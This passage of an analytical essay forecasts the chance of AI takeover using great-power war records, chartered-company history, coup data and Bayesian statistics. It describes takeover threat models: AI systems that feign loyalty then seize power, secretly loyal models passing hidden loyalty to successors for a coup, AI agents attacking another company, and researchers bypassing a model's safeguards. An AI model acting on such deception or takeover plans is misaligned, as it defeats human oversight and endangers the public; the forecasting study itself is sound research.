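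Copying affects the two sides' incentives for war in opposite ways. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a blog post, argues that an AI system that can copy itself at no cost has less to lose from fighting. Hidden copies would also make a non-aggression pact difficult to enforce. But copying gives humans less to gain from attacking first, because the case for preventive war depends on victory ending the threat. Suppose that in the first two-period example a copy survives, or another company rebuilds the system, and AI is as strong in the second period as it would have been without a war. A first strike is then worth at most 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 to humans, less than the 1.16 that peace could bring.

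Mutual dependence should discourage conflict for as long as it lasts. AI systems that attacked people now would be attacking the people who run their power stations. Goldstein, like Barnett, also expects trade to increase the benefits of peace. But the dependence could become one-sided. Robots might eventually maintain the power stations, while hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on AI. Shutting AI down would then greatly harm people, so they might no longer be willing to carry out the threat of a shutdown, which supports a grand bargain.

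A faster shift in power makes conflict more likely because Powell's condition for war depends on how far power shifts in one step. It also leaves less time to find allies or reach a settlement. The exception is a shift that is over before people notice it.

The comparison with states fails at its starting point because people design AI systems. In every case on Allison's list, the two powers already had separate interests, and neither had chosen what the other wanted. People decide how to train AI systems, and can test and change them before using them. If they do this well, AI may become very powerful without becoming a rival, and there will be nothing to bargain over. If they do it badly without noticing, the rival will already be working inside their companies and governments, a position no great power has ever given its challenger.

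The war record could therefore apply only if AI systems had goals that conflict with people's, acted together to some extent, and remained near parity with humans long enough for a contest. If a forecaster gave these conditions a 20% chance of all being met, the war rates of 54% to 75% from the different codings would imply an 11% to 15% chance of war. At 5%, the chance of war would be about 3% to 4%. Changing this judgement about AI affects the forecast much more than changing which historical cases to count.

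## Power shifts between AI companies and states

AI could also shift power between a company and its own government, or between rival states. People would still be in charge afterwards, but the winners would decide how carefully to build and use the next AI systems. These contests could therefore make an AI takeover more or less likely.

### Why a company is not a rising great power

In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). That is more than most countries produce in a year, but a valuation is weak evidence that a company is a rising power. It is what investors think the company's future profits are worth, and those profits depend on a state's courts to enforce the company's contracts and protect its property. The state pays for those courts, and for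 its police and army, out of the country's output.

A rising state also has its own territory, whereas an AI company has its headquarters, bank accounts and most of its staff in a country that someone else governs. That government can regulate the company, break it up or take it over. The US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and President Wilson took control of the country's railways in 1917. Standard Oil and the railway companies were very powerful, but they could not put up armed resistance.

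A government's legal power over companies weakens the usual motive for preventive war, which is that nobody can force a rising rival to keep its promises once it is stronger. A government can write a company's promises into law and enforce them, as long as its police and courts remain stronger than the company. It can also act early and with little effort, by issuing an order instead of sending an army. We should expect governments to intervene against companies far more often than states start preventive wars, and with far less violence. We can't use Allison's finding that 75% of the power transitions he studied ended in war to estimate how often governments will intervene or who will win.

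An AI company would more closely resemble a rising power if a government came to depend on it for defence. The government might then be unable to enforce the law against the company without the company's help. The nearest historical examples are the chartered companies, which had their own armies.

### The East India Company

*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) follows the English East India Company through the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders. The company began in 1600 as a trading venture with a royal charter. By 1661 the Crown had allowed it to raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, and by 1677 it could mint money. A voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months, so London could not supervise the company closely.

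In 1757 the East India Company's army won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to tax the province, which had about twice as many people as England. The company had traced its powers to its charter, but its leaders now began to claim that it held them in its own right. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain combined and had 50,000 soldiers.

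Parliament got its chance to intervene when the company ran short of money. War, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade had left it unable to pay the £400,000 a year it owed the government. Lord North, the prime minister, offered a £1.5 million bailout in return for more control, and the directors replied that they would rather go without. They lost, but kept many of their powers. In 1773 Parliament resolved that the company's territory and military powers belonged to the state, and in 1784 it set up a board to oversee the company and banned further conquests.

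Even so, the governor-general, Warren Hastings, kept fighting wars on his own authority. The House of Commons impeached him, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. The company stopped trading in 1833. The British government took over India in 1858 after a huge rebellion, and the company closed in 1874.

The state won, but it took 85 years to move from the first serious regulation of the company to direct rule of India. It had a major advantage because the company's army was in India while its directors, shareholders and charter were in London. In the early nineteenth century, Members of Parliament complained that such a company would endanger the state if its wealth were not so far away. An AI company keeps much of its wealth and technology at home, which makes it easier to seize but also more dangerous if the government waits too long.

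### How company rule usually ended

Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) compares the East India Company with other "company-states", which were profit-seeking businesses with sovereign powers of war, peace and government. They suited rulers who wanted an empire but could not afford to conquer or run one themselves. They declined once states could do this work and no longer wanted to share sovereignty. The table shows how five of the best-known companies stopped governing.

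| Company | End of its rule |
|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | The Dutch state took it over in 1796 and let its charter lapse in 1799 |
| English East India Company | The British government took over India in 1858 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | It gave up its territory to Canada in 1870 for £300,000 and carried on as a business |
| Royal Niger Company | The British government bought it out and took over its territory in 1900 |
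| British South Africa Company | It handed over the government of the two Rhodesias in 1923–24 |

None of the five chartered companies overthrew the government that chartered it. Their record is a better guide than the great-power record to a contest between an AI company and its home government, and it favours the government. However, most of these governments had decades to act, and governments facing AI companies may have less time.

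Company-states did defeat foreign states, such as Bengal, though not their own. A country that relies on a foreign AI company today cannot break it up or tax it into submission, and its access also depends on the company's home government. In early June 2026, for example, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos 5, its most powerful model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the EU lost that access within days because of an order from the US government.

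### Washington and the AI companies in 2026

That order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the US government. In February, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

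On June 2 Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to submit powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, no government had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

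Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that officials were worried because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, along with computing power for testing them. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

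These events suggest that the American government can still overrule a leading AI company quickly. The company complied with a single letter that took two of the world's most capable models out of use, though it disputed the reasons. Anthropic also asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models, which a dissatisfied rising power would be unlikely to do.

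*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) instead treats the reversal as a sign of weakness, because the government could not easily keep up the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The two readings are compatible, since the government can stop one company, but to stop a capability that several companies have, it would have to act against all of them, including foreign ones. The government also obtained concessions before backing down, so the reversal was not a complete win for Anthropic.

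The government's power over AI companies is less secure in law than in practice. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it. Lawyers even disagree about whether giving a foreigner remote access to a model counts as an export. The government also partly depends on Anthropic, the company it was punishing. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations while the company and the Pentagon were still in court.

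The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June controls in effect turned a voluntary system into a licensing system. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request. By mid-October the government had not published its framework for testing models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

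The government then took a softer approach in public. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. On December 3 the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Nobody yet knows what the government will do if a company misses a deadline.

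The government's June order restricted who could use two finished models, which does not show that the government controls AI development. Chatham House points out that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow the development of more advanced models. A company can keep improving a model that the public never sees, and the people with access to it might not need to defeat the government openly.

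### Coups

Political scientists have counted coups much more systematically than contests between companies and states. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's widely used dataset contains 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half (227) succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days.

The world had about 145 independent states on average in those years, so the average state had roughly a 5% chance of a coup attempt in a given year and a 2.6% chance of a successful one. But the risk was uneven. Africa and the Americas (mostly Latin America) had more than two-thirds of the attempts, and Europe had under 3%. The dataset has no attempts in the United States, and rich, long-established democracies hardly appear in it. French generals rebelled in Algiers in 1961, but their revolt collapsed within days.

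Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup is a bigger problem for forecasting than the uneven risk. They count attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting leader. This excludes company executives, who are not part of the state, and sitting leaders who seize more power than the law allows. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. Of these three groups, only military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition.

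Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and workers can strike, so a plotter has to win over enough of them. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove that obstacle. For example, a government might train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first, and rush to deploy them during a crisis. The head of state could then order an illegal seizure of power, and the robots might carry it out.

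The head of an AI company could take a less obvious route to power by ordering the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could then pass the loyalty on to its successors. If the army eventually bought AI systems with this hidden loyalty, he could use them to stage a coup without anyone else knowing of the plan beforehand. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could also use it to hack into military systems or design new weapons. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the remaining forces did not intervene.

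If this argument is right, historical coup rates understate the risk in a world with such AI, especially in stable democracies. Plotters would need fewer accomplices, so more people could attempt a coup, and fewer subordinates would be in a position to stop them. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for a week, but leaders who no longer depended on human supporters might stay in power indefinitely.

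But the rates could also fall. If several companies and agencies had equally capable AI, a government could use its own systems to uncover a plot. Forethought therefore recommends that companies check their models for secret loyalties and share access with several independent groups, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and the dataset does not help because all its coups depended on human soldiers.

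The 2026 controls on AI companies lower the risk of a coup in one way and raise it in another. Government oversight makes it harder for an executive to build a secretly loyal system. But if officials decide who may use the most capable models, they could reserve those models for themselves. In late June the government briefly limited Mythos 5 to a select group of American organisations. That group was much too large to plot a coup, but a future government could choose a smaller one.

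A coup by people who use AI differs from an AI takeover but could lead to one. The plotters would depend on their AI systems as completely as Egypt's sultans depended on the Mamluks. Forethought warns that if the systems only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while before the systems took power themselves. Plotters would have good reason to worry about this, since OpenAI did not know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face in July.

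### Rival states

Even for a rivalry between states, such as the United States and China, forecasters who use the great-power record need to adjust for the length of the forecast period. Allison's cases often lasted decades, but many AI forecasts cover only the next few years. If a rivalry lasts forty years and the risk of war is the same each year, a 75% chance of war over the whole period implies about 3.4% a year, or 16% over five years. The lowest of the recoded rates, 54%, implies about 9% over five years.

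AI could make those years more dangerous than average, because a state that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage from superintelligent AI would have a strong motive to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this motive as a deterrent. It argues that rivals would sabotage any state's race towards superintelligence, because that state might use the technology to dominate them or might lose control of it. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models and, if these failed, bomb the data centres.

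If every state expected this response, none would gain much by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it. If it worked, it would also reduce the risk of AI takeover, since no state could rush to build a system it did not know how to control.

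Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage is less stable than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so each state must judge how close the other is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such progress is hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot detect a better algorithm running inside it. A state that underestimated its rival's progress would act too late, while overestimating it might lead the state to start a war over a project that was years from success.

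States have tried preventive sabotage before. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would help Iraq build a bomb. The raid did not lead to a wider war, but Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret weapons programme. An attack on AI data centres might similarly push research into hiding, where foreign governments and safety researchers would find it harder to monitor. The raid is a poor guide to how the United States or China would respond to an attack because Iraq, unlike them, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

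A war between states could raise the chance of an AI takeover. Armies would have more reason to hand decisions to AI before testing it properly, and governments would be less willing to share warnings about dangerous systems. War would also tend to shift power from companies to states. President Wilson took over the railways eight months after the United States entered the First World War. A wartime government that took over its AI companies might drop safeguards that slowed their work.

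War could also make a takeover less likely by slowing AI development. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could leave AI companies short of computing power for years. Attacks on power stations and data centres would have a similar effect. People might use the delay to learn how to control AI, though a country at war would probably have other priorities.

The size of these effects is a guess. Suppose the chance of takeover is 5% without a war, and the chance of war is the 16% calculated above. The overall forecast rises to 5.8% if war would double the chance of takeover, and falls to 4.6% if war would halve it. The record of great-power wars helps to estimate the 16%, but it does not show whether a war would raise or lower the risk of takeover.

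## What a small sample can add to a takeover forecast

With only sixteen rivalries, luck could account for a good part of the 75% rate of war. If just one had ended differently, the rate would have been 69% or 81%. Statistics can measure this uncertainty, but in a forecast of AI takeover it matters less than doubt about whether the rivalries resemble the case of AI at all.

### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

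Suppose that every rivalry has the same unknown chance of ending in war, and that the outcomes do not affect one another. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior treats every value of that chance, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After *w* wars in *n* cases, the forecaster's estimate is

(*w* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

as if there had been one extra war and one extra peaceful transition. For Allison's list this gives 13/18, or about 72%. The Jeffreys prior, which Freitas-Groff used for inventions, adds half a war and half a peaceful transition instead, giving 12.5/17, or about 74%.

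*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that a uniform prior can pull estimates from small samples too far towards 50%. But the choice between the two priors hardly matters here, because with sixteen cases the resulting estimates differ by little more than one percentage point.

The same calculation also gives a range of plausible rates of war. Under the uniform prior, the forecaster's beliefs after seeing the cases follow a Beta(13, 5) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate is. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 50% to 90%, or from 51% to 91% under the Jeffreys prior.

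Statisticians have more than 55 ways of calculating such an interval. Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, compared eleven of them on a score that penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the true value. The uniform prior and the Wilson interval did best overall, and the Jeffreys prior did best when rates near 0% or 100% counted for more. The Wilson interval for Allison's list is 51% to 90%. The widely used Wald interval, which came last, gives 54% to 96%.

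Harvard's team tried to list every case, so a question about the past involves no sampling error. A forecast does, because it concerns a rivalry that is not on the list, and the forecaster has to treat the sixteen outcomes as evidence about a tendency that could have produced different ones.

The best single estimate for that next rivalry is still 72%, however wide the interval is. A wider interval means the estimate should change more in response to a new case. If the next rivalry ended peacefully, the estimate would fall to 13/19, or 68%, whereas an estimate based on a thousand cases would barely change.

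### Cases that depend on one another

The outcomes on Allison's list affected one another. The Hapsburgs appear in three cases that overlap in time. After they defeated and captured Francis I of France in 1525, he sought help from the Ottomans, whose wars with the Hapsburgs count as a separate case. Germany's defeat in 1918 helped cause its next war with Britain, and both that war and Japan's war with the United States became part of the Second World War.

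Alliances are one reason the wars on the list are linked. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap* argues that alliances explain wars better than shifts in power do, partly because an ally can drag a country into a fight it did not choose. If so, one alliance system can produce several of these wars, and counting each one separately exaggerates the evidence.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent cases would carry the same information. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and the correlation between outcomes within a group is *r*, the effective number of cases is

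*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Sixteen cases in four groups of four, with a correlation of one third within each group, provide as much information as 16/2 = 8 independent cases. Nobody has measured the true correlation, so eight is only an illustration.

With six wars in eight cases, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 70% and an interval of 40% to 93%. The estimate has hardly moved, but the interval now includes rates below one half. A peaceful outcome in the next case would now lower the estimate by six percentage points instead of four.

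### Errors outside the interval

Both intervals assume that Allison's team chose and coded every case correctly. MacDougall (2017), in *Destined for War*, a review of Allison's book, noticed that the book had replaced one case on the 2015 list with another. Both cases were peaceful, so the total stayed at twelve wars in sixteen cases, but the swap shows that the team itself was unsure which rivalries belonged on the list.

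Harvard's website also listed fourteen cases that the team might add later, seven of which had led to war. Adding all of them would give 19 wars in 30 cases (63%), with an interval of about 45% to 78% if the cases were independent. That interval is narrower than the original, even though the longer list would be easier to dispute. The Belfer Center says the second phase of the project will cover regional contests and less powerful states, so some of the fourteen may not be great-power transitions.

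The interval also doesn't account for doubt about whether great-power history is relevant to AI. Suppose historians found a thousand great-power transitions, agreed on how to code them, and counted 750 that led to war. The interval would shrink to about 72% to 78%. Forecasters would then know the rate for great powers precisely, but they would know no more about whether it applied to AI.

### A rate per transition and a rate per year

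Spreading the 75% over forty years gives an annual risk of 3.4%, but Allison's cases vary enormously in length. Spain and Portugal settled their dispute two years after Columbus first sailed. The Ottomans and the Hapsburgs fought on and off for more than 170 years. For a transition of *T* years with the same risk every year, the annual risk is

1 − 0.25^(1/*T*).

| Length of transition | Risk in one year | Risk over two years | Risk over five years |
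|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6.7% | 13% | 29% |
| 40 years | 3.4% | 7% | 16% |
| 100 years | 1.4% | 3% | 7% |

AI might pass from clear inferiority to clear superiority within a couple of years, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the danger builds up with time or comes from the change in power itself. If it builds up with time, as it would if wars grew out of occasional crises, two years near parity would carry a risk of perhaps 7%. If it comes from the change in power, however long that takes, the full 75% rate of war in Allison's cases could apply. Powell's bargaining model supports the second view, because a fast shift leaves less room for a deal. But the model does not give a rate, and all of Allison's cases unfolded at the speed of human governments.

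The choice between these two assumptions changes the estimate by a factor of about ten, while moving from one end of the 95% interval to the other changes it by little more than a factor of two, even with only eight independent cases.

### Constant risk and durable peace

Stephen Clare, who studies great-power conflict, measures how often wars occur over time instead of how often transitions lead to war. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people choosing careers, he notes that the past five centuries had about two great-power wars per century, which is a risk of 2% a year. If the risk never changed, the chance of at least one in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be 79%.

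The world had just gone 77 years without a great-power war. If the risk were a constant 2% a year, the chance of that would be 0.98^77, or 21%, so a run that long would be lucky but not astonishing. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objects that almost none of the analyses that find a decline in war allow for chance. Supporters of the "durable peace" view think the risk really has fallen, because of nuclear weapons, the spread of democracy, trade and international institutions.

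Clare gave both views some weight and let the long peace adjust it:

1. He started with a 65% probability that the risk was constant and a 35% probability that it had fallen by four fifths, to 0.4% a year.
2. The constant-risk view gave 77 peaceful years a 21% chance, and the durable-peace view gave them a 73% chance.
3. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.14 for constant risk and 0.26 for durable peace. Constant risk therefore falls to about 35%, and durable peace rises to 65%.
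4. Constant risk implies a 79% chance of war by 2100, and durable peace implies 27%. The weighted average is 45%.

Starting with 80% on constant risk gives 55%, and starting with 40% gives 35%. The sample is too small to settle the dispute, but it limits how far reasonable people can disagree about the result.

The 45% figure is well below Allison's rate for a single pair, even though it covers war between any of the great powers. Clare thinks Allison greatly overestimates how often power transitions end in war. He said he would be very surprised if a forecast of war between the United States and China this century came out above 50%, though he had not yet calculated one. 80,000 Hours says most other analyses find a smaller effect than Allison's, depending on their data and how they define a transition.

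Clare's figures need careful reading because he gives similar probabilities for different events. His later estimate of about 30% by 2050 is for any war between major powers that kills at least 1,000 soldiers in a year. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, also by Clare, gives about a one in three chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War over roughly a century. That figure comes from weighting three models, one of which allows for the small chance that an ordinary war becomes enormous.

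The starting rate is also mismatched. The two wars per century are "general" wars, which Levy defines as involving at least two thirds of the great powers and killing more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. Levy's broader count includes 64 wars with great powers on both sides, or about thirteen per century. If that rate had stayed constant, the chance of no such war since the Korean War ended in 1953 would be below one in ten thousand. The long peace is therefore strong evidence that smaller great-power wars have become rarer, but only weak evidence about the largest ones.

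Even a durable peace between states might not extend to AI. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and AI systems may have none. Democracies rarely fight one another, but an AI system is not a democracy. Someone who believes states have become more peaceful would need a separate argument for applying the lower rate to humans and AI.

### From war to takeover

A forecast of takeover adds the chance that humans lose a war to the chance that they lose control without one, and both depend on AI becoming a rival power in the first place. In symbols,

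takeover = *R* × (*W* × *V* + (1 − *W*) × *N*),

where *R* is the chance that AI becomes a rival power, *W* is the chance of war if it does, *V* is the chance that AI wins the war, and *N* is the chance that it takes over if there is no war. For simplicity, the formula assumes that AI cannot take over without first becoming a rival.

Some of these inputs can come from Allison's list. The uniform prior gives 72% for *W*. The rising power clearly won five of the twelve wars, which suggests 42% for *V*. Nothing on the list supplies *N*, so take 20% purely as an illustration. If AI is certain to become a rival, the forecast is

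0.72 × 0.42 + 0.28 × 0.20 = 0.36.

If AI has only a 50% chance of becoming a rival, the forecast is 18%.

The 42% is the most doubtful figure taken from history, because defeated great powers usually recovered and none of them faced a challenger as strong as AI might become. MacDougall suggests coding the cases by whether each power achieved its strategic aims rather than whether there was a war. War can serve those aims, as when Prussia's war with France in 1870 helped Bismarck unify Germany. A list coded this way would suit a takeover forecast better, though it still would not measure permanence.

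The next table starts from the 18% forecast and changes one input at a time. The ranges for war and victory are 95% intervals. The war interval assumes eight independent cases, and the victory interval treats the twelve wars as independent. The other two ranges are guesses.

| Input | Starting value | Low value | Takeover forecast | High value | Takeover forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a rival | 50% | 10% | 4% | 90% | 32% |
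| War, if AI is a rival | 72% | 40% | 14% | 93% | 20% |
| AI wins the war | 42% | 19% | 10% | 68% | 27% |
| AI takes over without a war | 20% | 5% | 16% | 60% | 23% |

The rate of war has the smallest effect on the forecast, because avoiding war only lowers the chance of takeover from 42% to 20%. Most of the argument over Allison's list is about this rate.

Who wins matters more to the forecast, but historians have argued about it much less. Across these ranges, the chance that AI becomes a rival matters most, and research on great powers can't narrow our estimate of it.

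### Weighting the tally

A forecaster who has already made an estimate from other evidence might combine it with the figure from Allison's list by taking a weighted average. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10% chance of takeover, and the forecaster gives the 36% figure a weight of one tenth. The result is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 36% = 12.6%.

The weight on the historical figure should reflect its relevance to AI takeover. A weight of one tenth can mean that the forecaster sees a 10% chance that a contest between humans and AI would follow the same odds as one between great powers. The next table repeats the calculation with other weights and three versions of the historical figure. The middle version uses 54%, the lowest of the recoded war rates.

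| Weight on the historical figure | 36% (AI certain to be a rival, 72% war rate) | 32% (AI certain to be a rival, 54% war rate) | 18% (AI 50% likely to be a rival, 72% war rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 10.8% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 23.0% | 21.0% | 14.0% |

At a weight of one tenth, recoding the wars lowers the result by 0.4 percentage points, and halving the chance that AI becomes a rival lowers it by 1.8 points. Raising the weight to one quarter adds 3.9 points.

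History can also lower the forecast. If AI has only a 20% chance of becoming a rival, the historical figure is 7%. Giving that figure a weight of one tenth lowers the forecast from 10% to 9.7%. People who cite Allison's tally as a reason for alarm about AI usually assume, without saying so, that AI will be a rival.

### Objections to averaging

Averaging can go badly wrong when the analogy is weak. If the analogy's 36% gets a weight of one tenth, the average can't fall below 3.6%, however strong the other evidence against a takeover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic finished with a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. If that were a takeover forecast, averaging would raise it about thirtyfold.

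One response is to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. This method still moves each forecast towards 36%, but it does not set the same minimum. The table again uses a weight of one tenth. Its starting forecasts are the sceptics' figure, the 10% from the earlier example, and the 20% at which the study's concerned group finished.

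| Forecast from other evidence | Ordinary average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 21.3% |

The two methods nearly agree unless the starting forecast is very low. For the sceptic, changing the formula hides a more basic conflict between the forecast and the weight given to the historical figure. That weight is a belief about AI, so it has to be consistent with the forecaster's other beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the 36% figure is right must put the risk at 3.6% or more, so 0.12% cannot be their real forecast. A sceptic who stands by 0.12% has to give the historical figure a weight of no more than about one in 300.

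Averaging can also count the same evidence twice. An ordinary average is correct only if the 10% is what the forecaster would believe after rejecting the great-power comparison, and few published forecasts meet that condition. Carlsmith and the sceptics had both already drawn on the outside view, so averaging their forecasts with a historical estimate counts history again.

Clare's average of two views, constant risk and durable peace, avoids most of these problems. Both views are about the risk of war between great powers, and each implies a probability for the 77 peaceful years, so those years could shift weight from one view to the other. No contest between humans and AI has yet tested the great-power comparison in this way, so its weight stays where the forecaster first set it.

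### Using history for one step

A forecaster can instead use history to inform a single step of the forecast and evidence about AI for the others. The forecaster then does not have to turn a record of wars into a probability of takeover, and can discount the cases for weak relevance before counting them.

Suppose that evidence about AI suggests a 30% chance of war if AI becomes a rival, and the forecaster trusts this as much as ten directly relevant cases, three of which ended in war. If each great-power rivalry is worth a tenth of a relevant case, Allison's list adds 1.2 wars in 1.6 cases. The new estimate is

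(3 + 1.2) / (10 + 1.6) = 36%.

With only eight independent rivalries, the estimate would be 33%. If every rivalry were fully relevant, it would be 58%. This method gives a small sample less influence than a large one, which a fixed weight would not do.

With the other inputs at their starting values, raising the chance of war from 30% to 36% increases the takeover forecast only from about 13% to 14%. Even treating the sixteen cases as fully relevant increases it only to 16%.

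The record of who won could affect the forecast more. The first four steps of Carlsmith's argument multiply to 13.5%. If the fifth step is the 19% to 68% range for a rising power's chance of victory, the takeover forecast is between 2.6% and 9.2%. Carlsmith's figure of 5.4% is near the middle. The record gives no reason to change that figure, but it suggests that nobody should be very confident in it. If only half of such defeats were permanent, the range would fall to between 1.3% and 4.6%.

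A forecaster who uses history for only one step can choose the step that gives the number they want. Using Allison's rate for the chance of war could raise the forecast, for example, while using the recovery of defeated powers for the chance that a loss is permanent could lower it. Forecasters can reduce this risk by deciding which steps the record may inform, and how relevant it is to each, before looking up the figures.
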